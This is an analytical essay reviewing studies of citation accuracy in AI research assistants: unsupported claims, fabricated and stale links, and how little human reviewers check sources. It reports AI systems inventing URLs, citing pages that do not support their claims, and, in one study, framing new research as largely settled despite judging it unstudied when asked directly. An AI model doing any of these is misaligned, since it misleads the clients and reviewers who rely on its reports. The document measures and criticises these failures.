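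| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
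| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4 is the clearest example of why a working link is poor evidence that a source supports a claim. Only one of its 2,159 links failed, and nearly all the pages were on topic, but fewer than half supported the claims they were cited for. A reviewer who opens each link and only glances at the page will find almost nothing wrong.

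Suppose the best model in the table writes a report with 40 citations. At its 76.8% support rate, about 31 of them support their claims and nine don't. A reviewer who carefully reads five of the 40 sources can expect to find one of the nine and miss the other eight. With GPT-5 Mini, about 24 of the 40 citations wouldn't support their claims.

Several scoring choices probably make these rates too pessimistic. The judge had to answer yes or no, and it counted a claim as unsupported if the page contradicted it, the page didn't mention it, or the judge was uncertain. A wrong deadline therefore counts the same as a correct deadline with a link to the wrong page. Onweller and colleagues call the result factual accuracy, but it measures whether the citation supports the claim, so many of the failed claims may be true.

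The rule that a link covers all the uncited sentences before it adds to the failures, since a model may have added the link to support only the last sentence. Page length could also matter. The judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of a page, or about 800 words, when testing relevance. The paper doesn't mention a similar limit for the test of support, but if there was one, the judge would have counted a deadline in article 40 of a long regulation as missing.

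The team adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but the paper doesn't report how often the judge and the reviewers agreed. Each model may also have answered only 30 queries rather than 130, because every figure in the table's first column is a multiple of 1/30, which 130 queries wouldn't produce. Small differences between models therefore mean little. The gap between relevance and support is much harder to dismiss, because it is at least 18 percentage points for every leading model.

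### Whether more searching makes citations worse

An agent's citations can become less accurate when it searches more. Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to different numbers of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150. As the limit rose, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude, while more than 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. The paper reports an average drop of about 42%, but this is the mean of the two drops in percentage points (62 and 22), not a relative decline.

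Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, which would fit the errors that Hirsch and colleagues found when agents merged documents. But the experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because an agent that can search more may also write a longer report with more specific claims, which are harder to support. GPT-5.4's score also fell unevenly. It dropped to 46% at 10 calls, stayed between 35% and 43% from 30 to 100 calls, and then halved at 150. The paper gives no sample sizes for this experiment, so the last fall may be partly chance. Without that fall, GPT-5.4's drop would be about 41 points instead of 62.

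*DeepTRACE*, by Venkit, Laban and colleagues, provides some evidence that more research does not always mean worse citations. In August 2025 they put 303 questions to nine public search and research tools. For each answer they made two grids, one showing which sources each statement cited and the other showing which sources supported it. Comparing the grids gives the share of citations that are accurate and shows which statements none of the listed sources supported.

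GPT-5's citations were accurate 79.1% of the time in deep research mode and 31.4% of the time with an ordinary web search. The share of relevant statements with no support was 12.5% in deep research mode and 58.9% with web search. But a research agent from You.com that listed an average of 199 sources had a citation accuracy of only 39.3%. How a system uses its sources seems to matter at least as much as how many it collects.

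DeepTRACE's figures need some caution. The LLM judge's decisions on support correlated moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators, and the researchers left out the roughly 15% of pages that their software couldn't read. The paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another. It also reports that 97.5% of the relevant statements from Perplexity's research mode had no support, which seems inconsistent with the same tool's citation accuracy of 58%.

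Limiting an agent to two searches would be a poor remedy. Its citations might be better, but a briefing on Marenia based on two pages would probably leave out more, and omissions are harder to find than unsupported citations.

### Why the measured rates differ so much

Other tests give very different rates, even for similar tasks. On DeepResearch Bench, which supplied some of Onweller and colleagues' questions, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research agent to 94% for Claude with search, according to Rao and colleagues' summary. OPPO's experts made the tasks more demanding, and most systems did worse on the same measure. OpenAI's o3 agent got 66% of its citations right, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 57% and Perplexity's 5%. A request that specifies every section of a report may be more useful to the client, but it creates more gaps for the agent to fill.

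In finance, *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) reports that readers can't verify 10% to 20% of claims from their citations. One report cited the right source but got a detail wrong, as with the Marenian deadline. It stated that the UK's competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, and linked to the regulator's page on the case. The timetable on that page gives the closing date as 3 November.

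*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gave three open models tools to search medical databases and tested them on unanswered biomedical questions. Only 0.7% of the 4,863 citations they produced had an identifier that led to no record, but an LLM judge found that 15.9% of the citations that did lead to a record pointed to a paper that didn't support the claim. In one case, a model stated that a Covid vaccine was about 91% effective, which is roughly correct, but cited an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The model had named the right trial in its text but given the wrong identifier.

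A second LLM judge, from a different model family, put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they could have missed support elsewhere in a paper. But when Jeong had 149 citations checked against the full text, the rate was 16.1%, almost the same as the original figure. In a small check, people who weren't medical experts found fewer wrong papers than the LLM judges did.

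The 15.9% looks much better than Onweller and colleagues' results, but Jeong's judge could also rate a citation as partly supporting the claim. It rated 37.4% of the real citations as supporting the claim and 46.7% as partly supporting it. If partial support counted as failure, about 63% would fail, slightly worse than GPT-5 Mini in Onweller and colleagues' test. Partial support is often a serious problem in a client report. For example, a page that confirms Marenia has a deadline, but not how long it is, partly supports the sentence about twelve months.

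One unsupported citation in five is a moderate assumption for planning a review, since most of the systems in these tests did worse. But none of the tests gives a rate that a company can apply directly to its own reports.

### New subjects, newer models and private documents

The companies have released newer models than the ones in Onweller and colleagues' table. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested six newer systems, including GPT-6 Astra, and found a problem that particularly affects recent subjects. Zyskind took 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers that appeared after the models were trained, and hid those papers from the models' searches, so as far as the models could find out, nobody had studied the questions.

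When it had to answer yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied. In ordinary answers, it stated this plainly only 8% of the time. The systems' answers tended to concede that the question was open but describe earlier work as having answered most of it. They claimed 43 times that a cited paper answered the question completely or almost completely, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When Zyskind asked the models to check the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims, so they could recognise most of the errors they had made when writing answers.

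A closely related source seems to cause much of this. On another set of unstudied questions, Zyskind replaced the most similar paper with one that shared only the general topic, and the share of answers that obscured the question's status fell from 61% to 33%. Better models may not solve the problem, because across 22 models, the more capable ones judged the questions more accurately but had a larger gap between their judgements and their ordinary answers. Building the answer from the model's yes-or-no judgement and its separate checks of the papers did help, raising GPT-6 Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%.

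AI models graded the answers, and questions about the novelty of academic research aren't typical of consulting. But the same error could easily appear in the Marenian briefing. Nobody has measured the cost of the month-old regulation, though someone may have studied a similar law in a larger country. An assistant could cite that study and write that research has largely settled the cost. The link would open and the study would be about data localisation, so the reviewer would have to notice that it concerns another country's law.

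Evidence on private company documents is scarce. Onweller and colleagues tested only web searches and name company document collections as a subject for later work. *Don't Stop Early* (2026) describes a research system that prepares internal sales briefings, which account executives helped to assess. The system improved on others in coverage and report quality, but neither measure shows how often a citation supports its claim. According to the paper, reliable tests for other company tasks would also take a lot of specialist work. There is little reason to expect private files to be safer than the web, because many companies keep old drafts and superseded policies next to the current ones, and an agent searching them also has to choose between conflicting versions.

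## How dead links arise and how common they are

Dead links are the easiest errors to find in a cited report, because a reviewer only has to click on them. But clicking on a dead link doesn't show whether the finance ministry removed the page cited in the Marenian briefing or the model made up the URL.

### Where dead links come from

A language model can write a web address the way it writes any other text, by adding one likely fragment after another. Addresses follow strong patterns. For example, the address of a regulation on a ministry's site often has a folder for regulations, then one for the year, then a few words from the document's title. A model that has learned this pattern can produce a believable address for the Payment Data Regulation without having seen the page.

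In *How Often Do AI Assistants Hallucinate Links?*, Law (2025) reports that a page called "newsletter" was among the nonexistent pages that visitors from AI assistants most often tried to open on the blog of Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools. Ahrefs has a newsletter, but no such page. In *ChatGPT is twice as likely to lead users to broken links*, Deda (2025) reports that ChatGPT sent visitors to about 70 nonexistent pages in three months on the site of SE Ranking, which sells similar tools. Site owners know what they have published, so they can tell better than outsiders whether an address was invented. Other websites had linked to about 20 of the 70 addresses, so an invented address can spread to pages that other assistants may read later.

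Models are most likely to invent links when the user asks for them and the model hasn't searched. Rao and colleagues cite a medical study by Wu and colleagues in which only 40% to 70% of the addresses from models without web access were valid. A model that has a search tool may not use it. Google Cloud's documentation page *Generate grounded answers with RAG* describes a setting that lets the service decide whether to search. The service scores each request from 0 to 1 for how much a search would help, and by default it searches only at 0.7 or above. A question about the latest Formula One race scores 0.97, and a request for a guacamole recipe scores 0.55. If a request below the threshold asks for links, the model has to supply them from memory.

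An agent that has searched can still get an address wrong. Rao and colleagues suggest that during long research a model may blend the addresses of several pages it has retrieved. For example, it might combine the folder from the address of a central bank's old notice with the title from the address of this month's press release. They couldn't test this because they had no access to the commercial agents' inner workings.

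Copying errors can also produce dead links. Many addresses contain long strings of digits, and one wrong digit can break the link. When several agents share the work, they may copy an address more than once. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone, in which errors enter both the facts and the citations, although they didn't test whether links worked. A miscopied address is less serious than an invented one, because the right page exists and a reviewer can search for it by title. But if the miscopied address belongs to another page, the link will open, and the result is an unsupported citation.

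Sometimes the assistant gives the right address, but the site has removed the page. A search engine works from an index, a stored record of pages it visited earlier, so it can return a page that has since disappeared. The model may have read a stored copy of the page, in which case its sentence can be accurate and well supported even though the link is dead. According to Law, a model can also reproduce an old address from its training text.

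### Links that open only for the employee

Some links work during the review but expire before the client opens them. When Google Cloud's service answers from a web search, it gives each source a temporary address that redirects to the publisher's page. According to the documentation, these addresses work for up to 30 days. If the junior consultant pastes them into the Marenian briefing, they may all open during the review but fail when the client's lawyers read the briefing two months later. The service also supplies the name of the publisher's site, so the lawyers may know which site to search, but not which page was cited.

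The same service can return a document number, title, page number and cloud storage location for a company's own files, which outside readers normally can't open. Subscriptions cause a similar problem, because an employee who is logged in to a legal database sees the judgment, while the client sees a login page.

Most link tests don't count a link as dead if it leads to a working site that blocks access, for example with a paywall. For a client without a subscription, a paywalled link is no more useful than a dead one. Rao and colleagues used a real browser to reopen 600 links that had given their software an unclear reply, and 57% led to a working site that blocked access.

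### How to tell a removed page from an invented one

Rao and colleagues classify each link in four steps:

1. Their software asks the site for the page's status, while presenting itself as an ordinary browser. If the site refuses this short request, the software asks for the whole page.
2. An error message, a failed connection or a timeout makes the link dead. The exception is the reply "403 forbidden", which sites often send to automated visitors while showing the page to people. The software leaves these links out of the dead count.
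3. The software looks up each dead address in the Wayback Machine.
4. If the archive has a copy from any date, the link is stale. If it has none, the link is fabricated.

The second step matters a great deal for research reports because large academic publishers block automated visitors. In the researchers' largest test, between 6.6% and 17% of links returned "403 forbidden", depending on the model. The browser check found that only 0.3% of links that had returned this code were dead, which supports the exception.

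Failed connections are more of a problem because the procedure counts them as dead, yet 52% of the links that had failed to connect led to a live or blocked page in the browser check. In the largest test, roughly 2.4% of the distinct links failed to connect. If half of those were wrongly counted as dead, the dead rate for that test is about one percentage point too high.

The procedure also can't distinguish between kinds of wrong address. Miscopied addresses, blends of two real ones and pure inventions normally have no archived copy, so the procedure counts them all as fabricated. It does the same with temporary addresses that have expired.

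### Results for ten systems

Rao and colleagues applied this procedure to answers that ten systems had given to the 100 questions in DeepResearch Bench. The table ranks the systems by their share of fabricated links.

| System | Links | Dead | Fabricated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
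| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

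The share of dead links ranges from about 5% to 18%, and the share of fabricated links from 3% to 13%. The paper reports 53,090 links in total, but the ten systems' links add up to 23,269. The larger number probably includes links from some of the 13 systems that the researchers excluded because they lacked usable data.

Together, the two deep research agents fabricated 10.7% of their links, and the eight search-augmented models fabricated 4.8%. Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents fabricate more, but that conclusion depends almost entirely on Google's agent, which supplied 73% of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent fabricated 3.5%, less than the average search-augmented model. The table does show that Google's deep research process fabricated a much larger share of its links than a brief search with the same underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro (13.3% against 4.8%).

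An average report from Google's agent has 113 links, of which about 21 would be dead, including 15 that were fabricated. An average report from OpenAI's agent has 41 links, of which about four would be dead, including only one or two that were fabricated. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's system may restrict the model to addresses it visited during the research, which would prevent most fabricated links but not links to pages that have since been removed. That would fit the results, since about two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's agent were stale.

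Besides a slow search index, a delay before testing could explain why so many links were stale. The researchers used answers that the benchmark's creators had collected earlier, so some pages may have disappeared after the agent wrote the report but before the test. A reviewer who had checked the report on the day the agent finished it might have found fewer than four dead links.

Rao and colleagues point out that tests of whether a source supports a claim assume that the page opens. Dead links therefore also make the results look too favourable. If the 78% citation accuracy of OpenAI's agent on DeepResearch Bench excludes dead links, about 70% of all its citations would both open and support the claim.

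### Whether the fabricated share is a minimum

Rao and colleagues describe their fabricated shares as conservative lower bounds. This is doubtful because the Wayback Machine hasn't saved every page, and when a real page disappears without an archived copy, the procedure labels it fabricated. The researchers acknowledge this in a footnote and in their discussion of limitations, but argue that other errors outweigh it. Their main argument is that the unclear replies they left out must include some dead links. Leaving them out could make the dead share too low, but that doesn't show that the links labelled fabricated never existed.

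The size of the problem depends on how many vanished pages the archive has missed. The Internet Archive, which runs the Wayback Machine, estimates this in *Gone but Not Forgotten*. It looked up 5.4 million addresses of real pages that Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) had collected for *When Online Content Disappears*, a Pew Research Center study of vanished web pages. About 26% of the addresses were dead, 16% with a copy in the archive and 10% without. The procedure would therefore wrongly label about four in ten of these dead pages as fabricated.

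If the archive had missed the same share of the pages that the assistants cited, the true stale share would be the measured one divided by 16/26. For OpenAI's agent, this gives 6.6% ÷ 0.615, or about 10.7%, slightly more than its total dead share of 10.1%. Every link labelled fabricated could therefore have been a real page that the archive had missed. The fabricated shares of the two Claude models also fall to about zero. For Google's agent, the stale share rises from 5.2% to about 8.5%, which still leaves 10% fabricated.

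This correction is probably too large. Search engines tend to return prominent pages, which archives are more likely to have saved. The Internet Archive also tested links from New York Times articles published in 2013 and had copies of about 95% of the dead pages. With that coverage, the fabricated share for OpenAI's agent would fall only from 3.5% to about 3.2%. But the articles came from the archive, which makes it more likely that the archive had also saved the pages they linked to. The true figure for the cited pages is probably between the two estimates.

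The correction makes no difference for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, because none of their roughly 109 dead links had an archived copy. If these had been real pages that later disappeared, the archive should have saved many of them. The lookup itself may have failed, for instance because a tracking code at the end of an address prevented a match. If the lookup worked, this is the strongest sign in the study that the links were invented.

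Fabricated links can also be missed. Some sites return a normal-looking page, such as the homepage, for any address, even an invented one, so a fabricated link can count as live. If the archive has saved one of these pages, the link can count as stale. Rao and colleagues think this is rare. The estimated range of 3% to 13% could be too high or too low.

The weakness matters more for obscure and recent subjects, because the archive may not yet have visited a month-old page on a small country's ministry website. If the Marenian ministry has moved its regulation to a new address, the old address could easily look fabricated. The reviewer should search the ministry's site before concluding that the model invented the source.

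### Differences between fields

To compare subjects, Rao and colleagues used 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. They collected 168,021 links from three search-augmented models, and 8.2% of the links were dead. The rate was 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

GPT-5.1's figure depends on how its Reddit links are counted. Reddit supplied 18% of the model's links and blocks rapid automated checks. The researchers counted all the Reddit links as live after opening some by hand. Without them, 10.4% of GPT-5.1's remaining links are dead.

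The share of dead links was lowest in business (5.4%) and highest in theology (11.4%). It was also low in architecture (5.5%), journalism (6.0%) and economics (6.2%), and high in classical studies (11.1%) and healthcare (10.8%). The theology figure comes from a small sample, with a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. Rao and colleagues suggest that specialised or fast-changing websites lose more pages, and that healthcare organisations often reorganise their sites and withdraw old guidance.

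The share of dead links sometimes depended more on the model than on the field. In healthcare, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In mathematics, only 4.0% of Claude's links were dead. Rates also varied widely within fields. On questions from general practitioners, 21.4% of links were dead, about twice the healthcare average.

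These figures provide little evidence about fabrication because the links came from the lists of sources that the models' search tools returned, not from the written answers. The models had no opportunity to invent these links and may have cited only some of them. The comparison therefore mostly reflects how many missing pages the search tools returned in each field. The low figure for business is encouraging for consultants, but it doesn't show that assistants invent fewer addresses on business subjects.

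### Ordinary link rot

Links that people write also stop working, which is known as link rot. The Pew team took a random sample of almost a million web pages, about 90,000 from each year between 2013 and 2023, and tried to open them in October 2023. By then, 38% of the pages from 2013 and 22% of those from 2021 were gone. Even among pages that an archive had recorded earlier in 2023, 8% were gone. In most cases, the site still worked but the page had disappeared.

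Chapekis and colleagues also followed links on existing pages and found that 5% of links on news sites were dead, 6% on government sites and 11% in Wikipedia's references. These figures are conservative, because the team treated timeouts as working links and counted a page as gone only if its domain had vanished or the server gave one of nine definite error codes.

Most of the ten systems do no worse than human editors, but the comparison favors the assistants because their reports are new, while links on news sites and in Wikipedia may be many years old. Fresh search results are a fairer baseline. Law found that 0.84% of the pages in Google's top 20 results returned "404 not found", the usual message for a missing page. Deda found 0.65% for ordinary Google results. An assistant that has just searched and copied the addresses correctly should therefore have about one missing page in 100 links.

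In Law's data, 0.86% of Gemini's links and 0.87% of Perplexity's were dead, almost the same as for Google's own results. Law suggests that both assistants take their links from Google's index, including its missing pages. ChatGPT's rate was 2.38%, which suggests some additional cause, such as invented links. Three months later, Deda found a rate of 1.22% for ChatGPT among 145,463 links, after leaving out "403 forbidden" replies.

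These figures are much lower than those in Rao and colleagues' study, partly because Law and Deda defined dead links more narrowly. Law could also check only addresses already in Ahrefs's database, which held about 65% of the total and probably lacked most of the invented ones. Deda used everyday search questions, which lead to more prominent pages than specialist research does. Both companies sell search-marketing services and have some interest in the subject, but their results for Google are similar.

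### Newer models and different tests

The ten systems in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and the companies have since replaced most of the models. Onweller and colleagues tested more recent ones in 2026 and found that between 94.1% and 100% of the leading models' links worked. They counted "403 forbidden" replies and timeouts as failures, yet the share of dead links was still at most 6%, compared with 5% to 18% for the older systems.

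Some of the apparent progress newer models have made on dead links must come from differences in how the studies tested them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears in both studies, yet only 1.1% of its links failed in Onweller and colleagues' test, while 9.4% were dead in Rao and colleagues' comparison of fields.

The most likely reason for the difference is that Onweller and colleagues tested the links in finished reports, while Rao and colleagues' comparison of fields used everything the search tools had returned. A model that fails to open a page may leave it out of the report. The prompts may also have mattered, since Rao and colleagues asked for academic sources. Onweller and colleagues also used software that could load pages that depend on scripts, which may have kept some working links from being counted as dead.

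This explanation doesn't cover the ten older systems, whose links Rao and colleagues did take from the written answers. Real improvement has probably occurred since then. However, Onweller and colleagues gave each model a search tool in their own research system and didn't test the deep research products that Google and OpenAI sell, so their results don't show whether Google's agent still gives 21 dead links per report.

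### The chance that every link works

Small differences in the dead share have a large effect on a long report. If each link has the same chance p of being dead, and one link's failure tells us nothing about the others, the chance that all n links work is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

OpenAI's older agent gave about 41 links per report, and 10.1% of them were dead. At that rate, about 99% of reports would contain at least one dead link (1 − 0.899⁴¹). In Onweller and colleagues' test, 1.3% of Claude Opus 4.5's links were dead, so about 41% of reports with 40 links would contain at least one (1 − 0.987⁴⁰).

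In practice, links tend to fail in groups. If the Marenian ministry reorganises its website, all the briefing's links to it may stop working at once. More reports will therefore have no dead links than the formula gives, and the others will have more. The average is still about four dead links per report for the older agent and one every two reports for Claude Opus 4.5.

The calculation applies to the day of the test. The 8% of pages from 2023 that Pew found dead had disappeared within about half a year of the archive's visit. If the sources in a client report disappeared at the same rate, a report with 40 working links at release would have about three dead ones six months later. Official documents may last longer than the average web page. A client who finds a dead link at that point can't tell from the link alone whether the page was there when the reviewer approved the report.

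## What reviewers are asked to check and what they do check

Courts, professional bodies and consultancies tell people to review AI-assisted work before releasing it. Lawyers have the most precise rules, because their signature on each court filing has legal consequences.

### What the rules require

The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to the state's court rules (22 NYCRR) in March, with effect from 1 June. Under the statewide policy, lawyers and parties may use AI to prepare papers and don't have to tell the court. The order also includes a model rule that each court may choose to adopt. Under that rule, anyone who uses AI on a filing must "carefully review the paper and independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. The signature certifies both that the review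 took place and that the paper contains nothing fabricated, so an honest review that misses an invented case doesn't satisfy the rule.

Mondaq's *The more things change the more they stay the same* reports that the advisory committee behind the proposal said the new text created no new duty, because people already had to review their papers for accuracy before filing them. Under the existing rules, a signature certifies that a paper contains no false material statement of fact. If the Marenian briefing were a court filing, the new text would clearly cover the invented study, and the older rule would probably cover the wrong deadline. Neither mentions omissions, such as the missing exemption for small firms.

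The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which applies the association's model conduct rules to AI, is more flexible. According to *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), the opinion requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of a tool's capabilities and limitations. How much of the output they verify should depend on the tool and the task, and they may check less if earlier experience gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the tool's results.

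An article in the National Law Review calls this guidance wrong because it suggests that tools designed for legal work may need less checking. The Mississippi Bar has copied the guidance's language into its own opinion. Research that Williams cites gives the objection some support. Magesh and colleagues found that commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Dahl and colleagues found much higher rates, 58% to 82%, for older general-purpose models, but the legal tools' error rates are still too high to justify less checking.

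Consultancies publish much less detail. KPMG released a report in October 2025 and withdrew it in 2026 after several organisations said that its claims about them were wrong. A spokesperson said the firm expects its people to use "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources" (The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*). KPMG also said that employees may have breached its internal rules on AI (Business Today's *KPMG pulls AI report after companies flag made up case studies*, 2026). In the month the report came out, Tadros (2025) reported that KPMG, EY, PwC and Boston Consulting Group all said their advisers checked AI output before it went to clients. In these statements, the firms did not say how many sources a reviewer should open or who should open them.

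*AI content review is crucial*, an article in AB, the magazine of the accountants' body ACCA, gives a fuller list of checks for work that will inform decisions. The reviewer should confirm that the writer used approved tools and standard prompts, labelled the AI-generated parts, and reported performance measures and confidence levels. The reviewer should also verify the inputs and sources by hand and test whether the figures make sense. Only the last two checks would find an error in the Marenian briefing, but the labels could still help a manager decide which paragraphs to check first.

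### Careful review without error rates

Williams, who works for New York's appellate courts and the University at Buffalo, argues that nobody can comply with these duties properly on the available evidence. To decide how much to check, a lawyer needs to know how often the tool fails at the task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to notice them. Existing studies measure failure rates for a few products at a single point in time. According to Williams, they don't grade severity or measure how easily people detect the errors.

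Research on how people use automation provides a clearer goal than "careful review", since it measures how often a person accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Both rates matter, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error but gain nothing from the tool. A signature certifying that a review took place doesn't show either rate.

Williams finds that legal institutions use procedures in place of evidence that AI tools are reliable. The New York State Bar Association acknowledged that independent benchmarks were unavailable, yet told lawyers to vet tools for reliability. Guidance for legal aid organisations tells each organisation to establish its own error rates, although few have the staff or expertise to do so. Law firms write policies, run small pilots and train their employees. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case in Mississippi,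 a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the lawyer's firm already had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output.

The New York courts' interim policy for their judges and staff describes general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal writing and research because they may fabricate citations and analysis. The policy lets the courts' technology division approve products, but approval means only that a product is technologically safe, not that it is good at any particular task.

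One could reply to Williams that a reviewer can find invented references without knowing how often the tool makes them up. A lawyer, for example, can look up every case in a filing. Williams largely concedes this, describing citation checking as "a defined task with adequate tool support" and naming a product from the legal database Westlaw. AB magazine similarly argues that checking citations by hand would have exposed the invented ones in reports by Deloitte and KPMG.

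The reply works for nonexistent references and dead links, but not for omissions, which, as Williams points out, a reviewer can find only by repeating the research. Unsupported citations fall in between because a reviewer can find them but may not have time to read every source. It would help a reviewer who can read only ten of forty sources a great deal to know that the tool often gets deadlines wrong and rarely gets names wrong. Williams's criticism therefore applies most strongly to Opinion 512, which lets lawyers adjust their effort to evidence they mostly don't have. It applies least to New York's model rule, since a reviewer can look up every case and statute in a filing.

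### How often people open the sources

Many organisations don't review all their AI-generated content. In a McKinsey survey cited in Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI*, 27% of respondents whose organisations use generative AI said employees review everything it produces before use. About as many said people check a fifth of it or less. The survey covers all kinds of content, including drafts that may never be shared outside the organisation, so full review could be more common for client reports. The results also depend on respondents knowing what their colleagues do.

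In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The students asked questions such as why leaves change colour in autumn and whether renewable energy or carbon capture does more against climate change. They had to study each answer and judge its accuracy, but received no instructions about references. The researchers recorded how often the students moved the cursor over a reference, which usually opens a preview, and how often they clicked through to the source.

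The hovering and clicking rates were both below 25% for every system. ChatGPT had the highest, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students still rated their satisfaction with most systems' answers above 4 out of 5. Satisfaction was high even for systems with poor references, such as Qwen, which scored lowest for reference accuracy in the researchers' own assessment.

ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer. If the click rate is the share of references clicked, which the paper doesn't state, a typical student opened about one source per answer, even though judging accuracy was the whole task. However, someone who remembers a biology lesson can judge an explanation of autumn leaves without opening a source, and students faced no consequences for a wrong judgment. The systems also date from July 2025, and cursor movements don't show what people read. A consultant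 whose name goes on the report has more reason to check than these students did, but a consultant with 40 links also has more to check.

### What academic reviewers say they check

Like reviewers of a client report, academic peer reviewers read someone else's finished text and have to decide how far to trust its references. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, surveyed researchers about this. They posted a link on social media, emailed 300 people from the author lists and programme committees of leading conferences, and got 94 valid responses. Of the 30 respondents who answered the questions for reviewers, 76.7% said they don't thoroughly check references, and 80% said they had never suspected that a reference in a submission was fake.

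With only 30 reviewers, the true share who don't check thoroughly could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 88%, even if the sample were random. It wasn't random, because people chose whether to answer, and those who care about citations may have been more likely to do so. The finding that most reviewers don't check thoroughly is still fairly safe, because people rarely claim to check less than they do.

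In the same survey, a much more reassuring 86.7% reported verifying citations. Xu and colleagues doubt this figure because respondents also admitted to careless habits, and people tend to overstate their diligence in surveys. Of the 94 respondents, 41.5% said they copy reference records into their papers without checking them. Of the 75 who use AI, 17.3% said they cite AI-suggested papers without reading them.

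Some of the contradiction may arise because people mean different things by "verifying". A researcher who finds a paper's title in Google Scholar has verified that the paper exists, and may honestly report having verified the citation without reading the paper. People may also check their own references more carefully than other people's. Either way, a colleague's statement that "the citations have been verified" means little unless the colleague explains what they checked.

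When asked what they would do about a suspicious reference, 44.4% of respondents said they would ignore it or check it without telling anyone. Most respondents (74.5%) thought peer review was ineffective or not very effective at catching citation errors.

### Why people check so little

This is probably largely because checking seldom turned anything up. Xu and colleagues also examined 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 739 invalid citations, or about one in 3,000, which either led to no traceable work or had seriously wrong details. At 39 references per paper, a reader would have to check every reference in about 76 papers to find one. The share of papers with invalid citations rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020 to 2024 to 1.61% in 2025. That was still low enough that many careful reviewers would never have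 come across a fake reference, so the 80% who had never suspected one weren't necessarily negligent.

People searching for something that seldom appears are also more likely to miss it when it does, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues described it in 2005. It could mean that reviewers pay less attention as the tools improve and errors become rarer, although none of the studies here tested that with citations.

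Reviewers can easily carry over habits from checking documents written by people. Invented studies used to be rare and came from fraud or carelessness, so it made sense to trust references by default. In a draft from an AI research assistant, one citation in five may not support its claim. Clicking on the links does little to reveal this, and a reviewer who finds that all 40 links open may feel reassured and stop there.

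Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, has a similar effect. Ouyang and Narechania suggest that their students treated the chatbots as authoritative experts and judged answers by whether they sounded plausible. The researchers say this needs further study. Their design can't separate trust in machines from ordinary laziness, because no students judged the same answers presented as a human's work.

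Plausibility is an especially poor guide to accuracy when the text is fluent. When a human writer's research is weak, the writing often shows other signs of haste, such as a clumsy sentence or a half-finished reference. A language model writes the invented figure of 140 firms in the same even prose as the correct facts around it. Xu and colleagues argue that people accept AI citations partly because the format is right, with the author, title, journal and year in their usual places. Checking that a reference looks complete is also much quicker than checking that it is real.

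Time pressure limits even sceptical reviewers. In Xu and colleagues' audit, a team of 16 people needed about a month to check 2,530 software-flagged citations by hand, or roughly eight per person per day if they worked full time. These were difficult cases, since the software had already failed to find a match, and more than one person checked each citation. But the suspicious references in a client report are difficult cases too, and the reviewer may have only an afternoon to check them.

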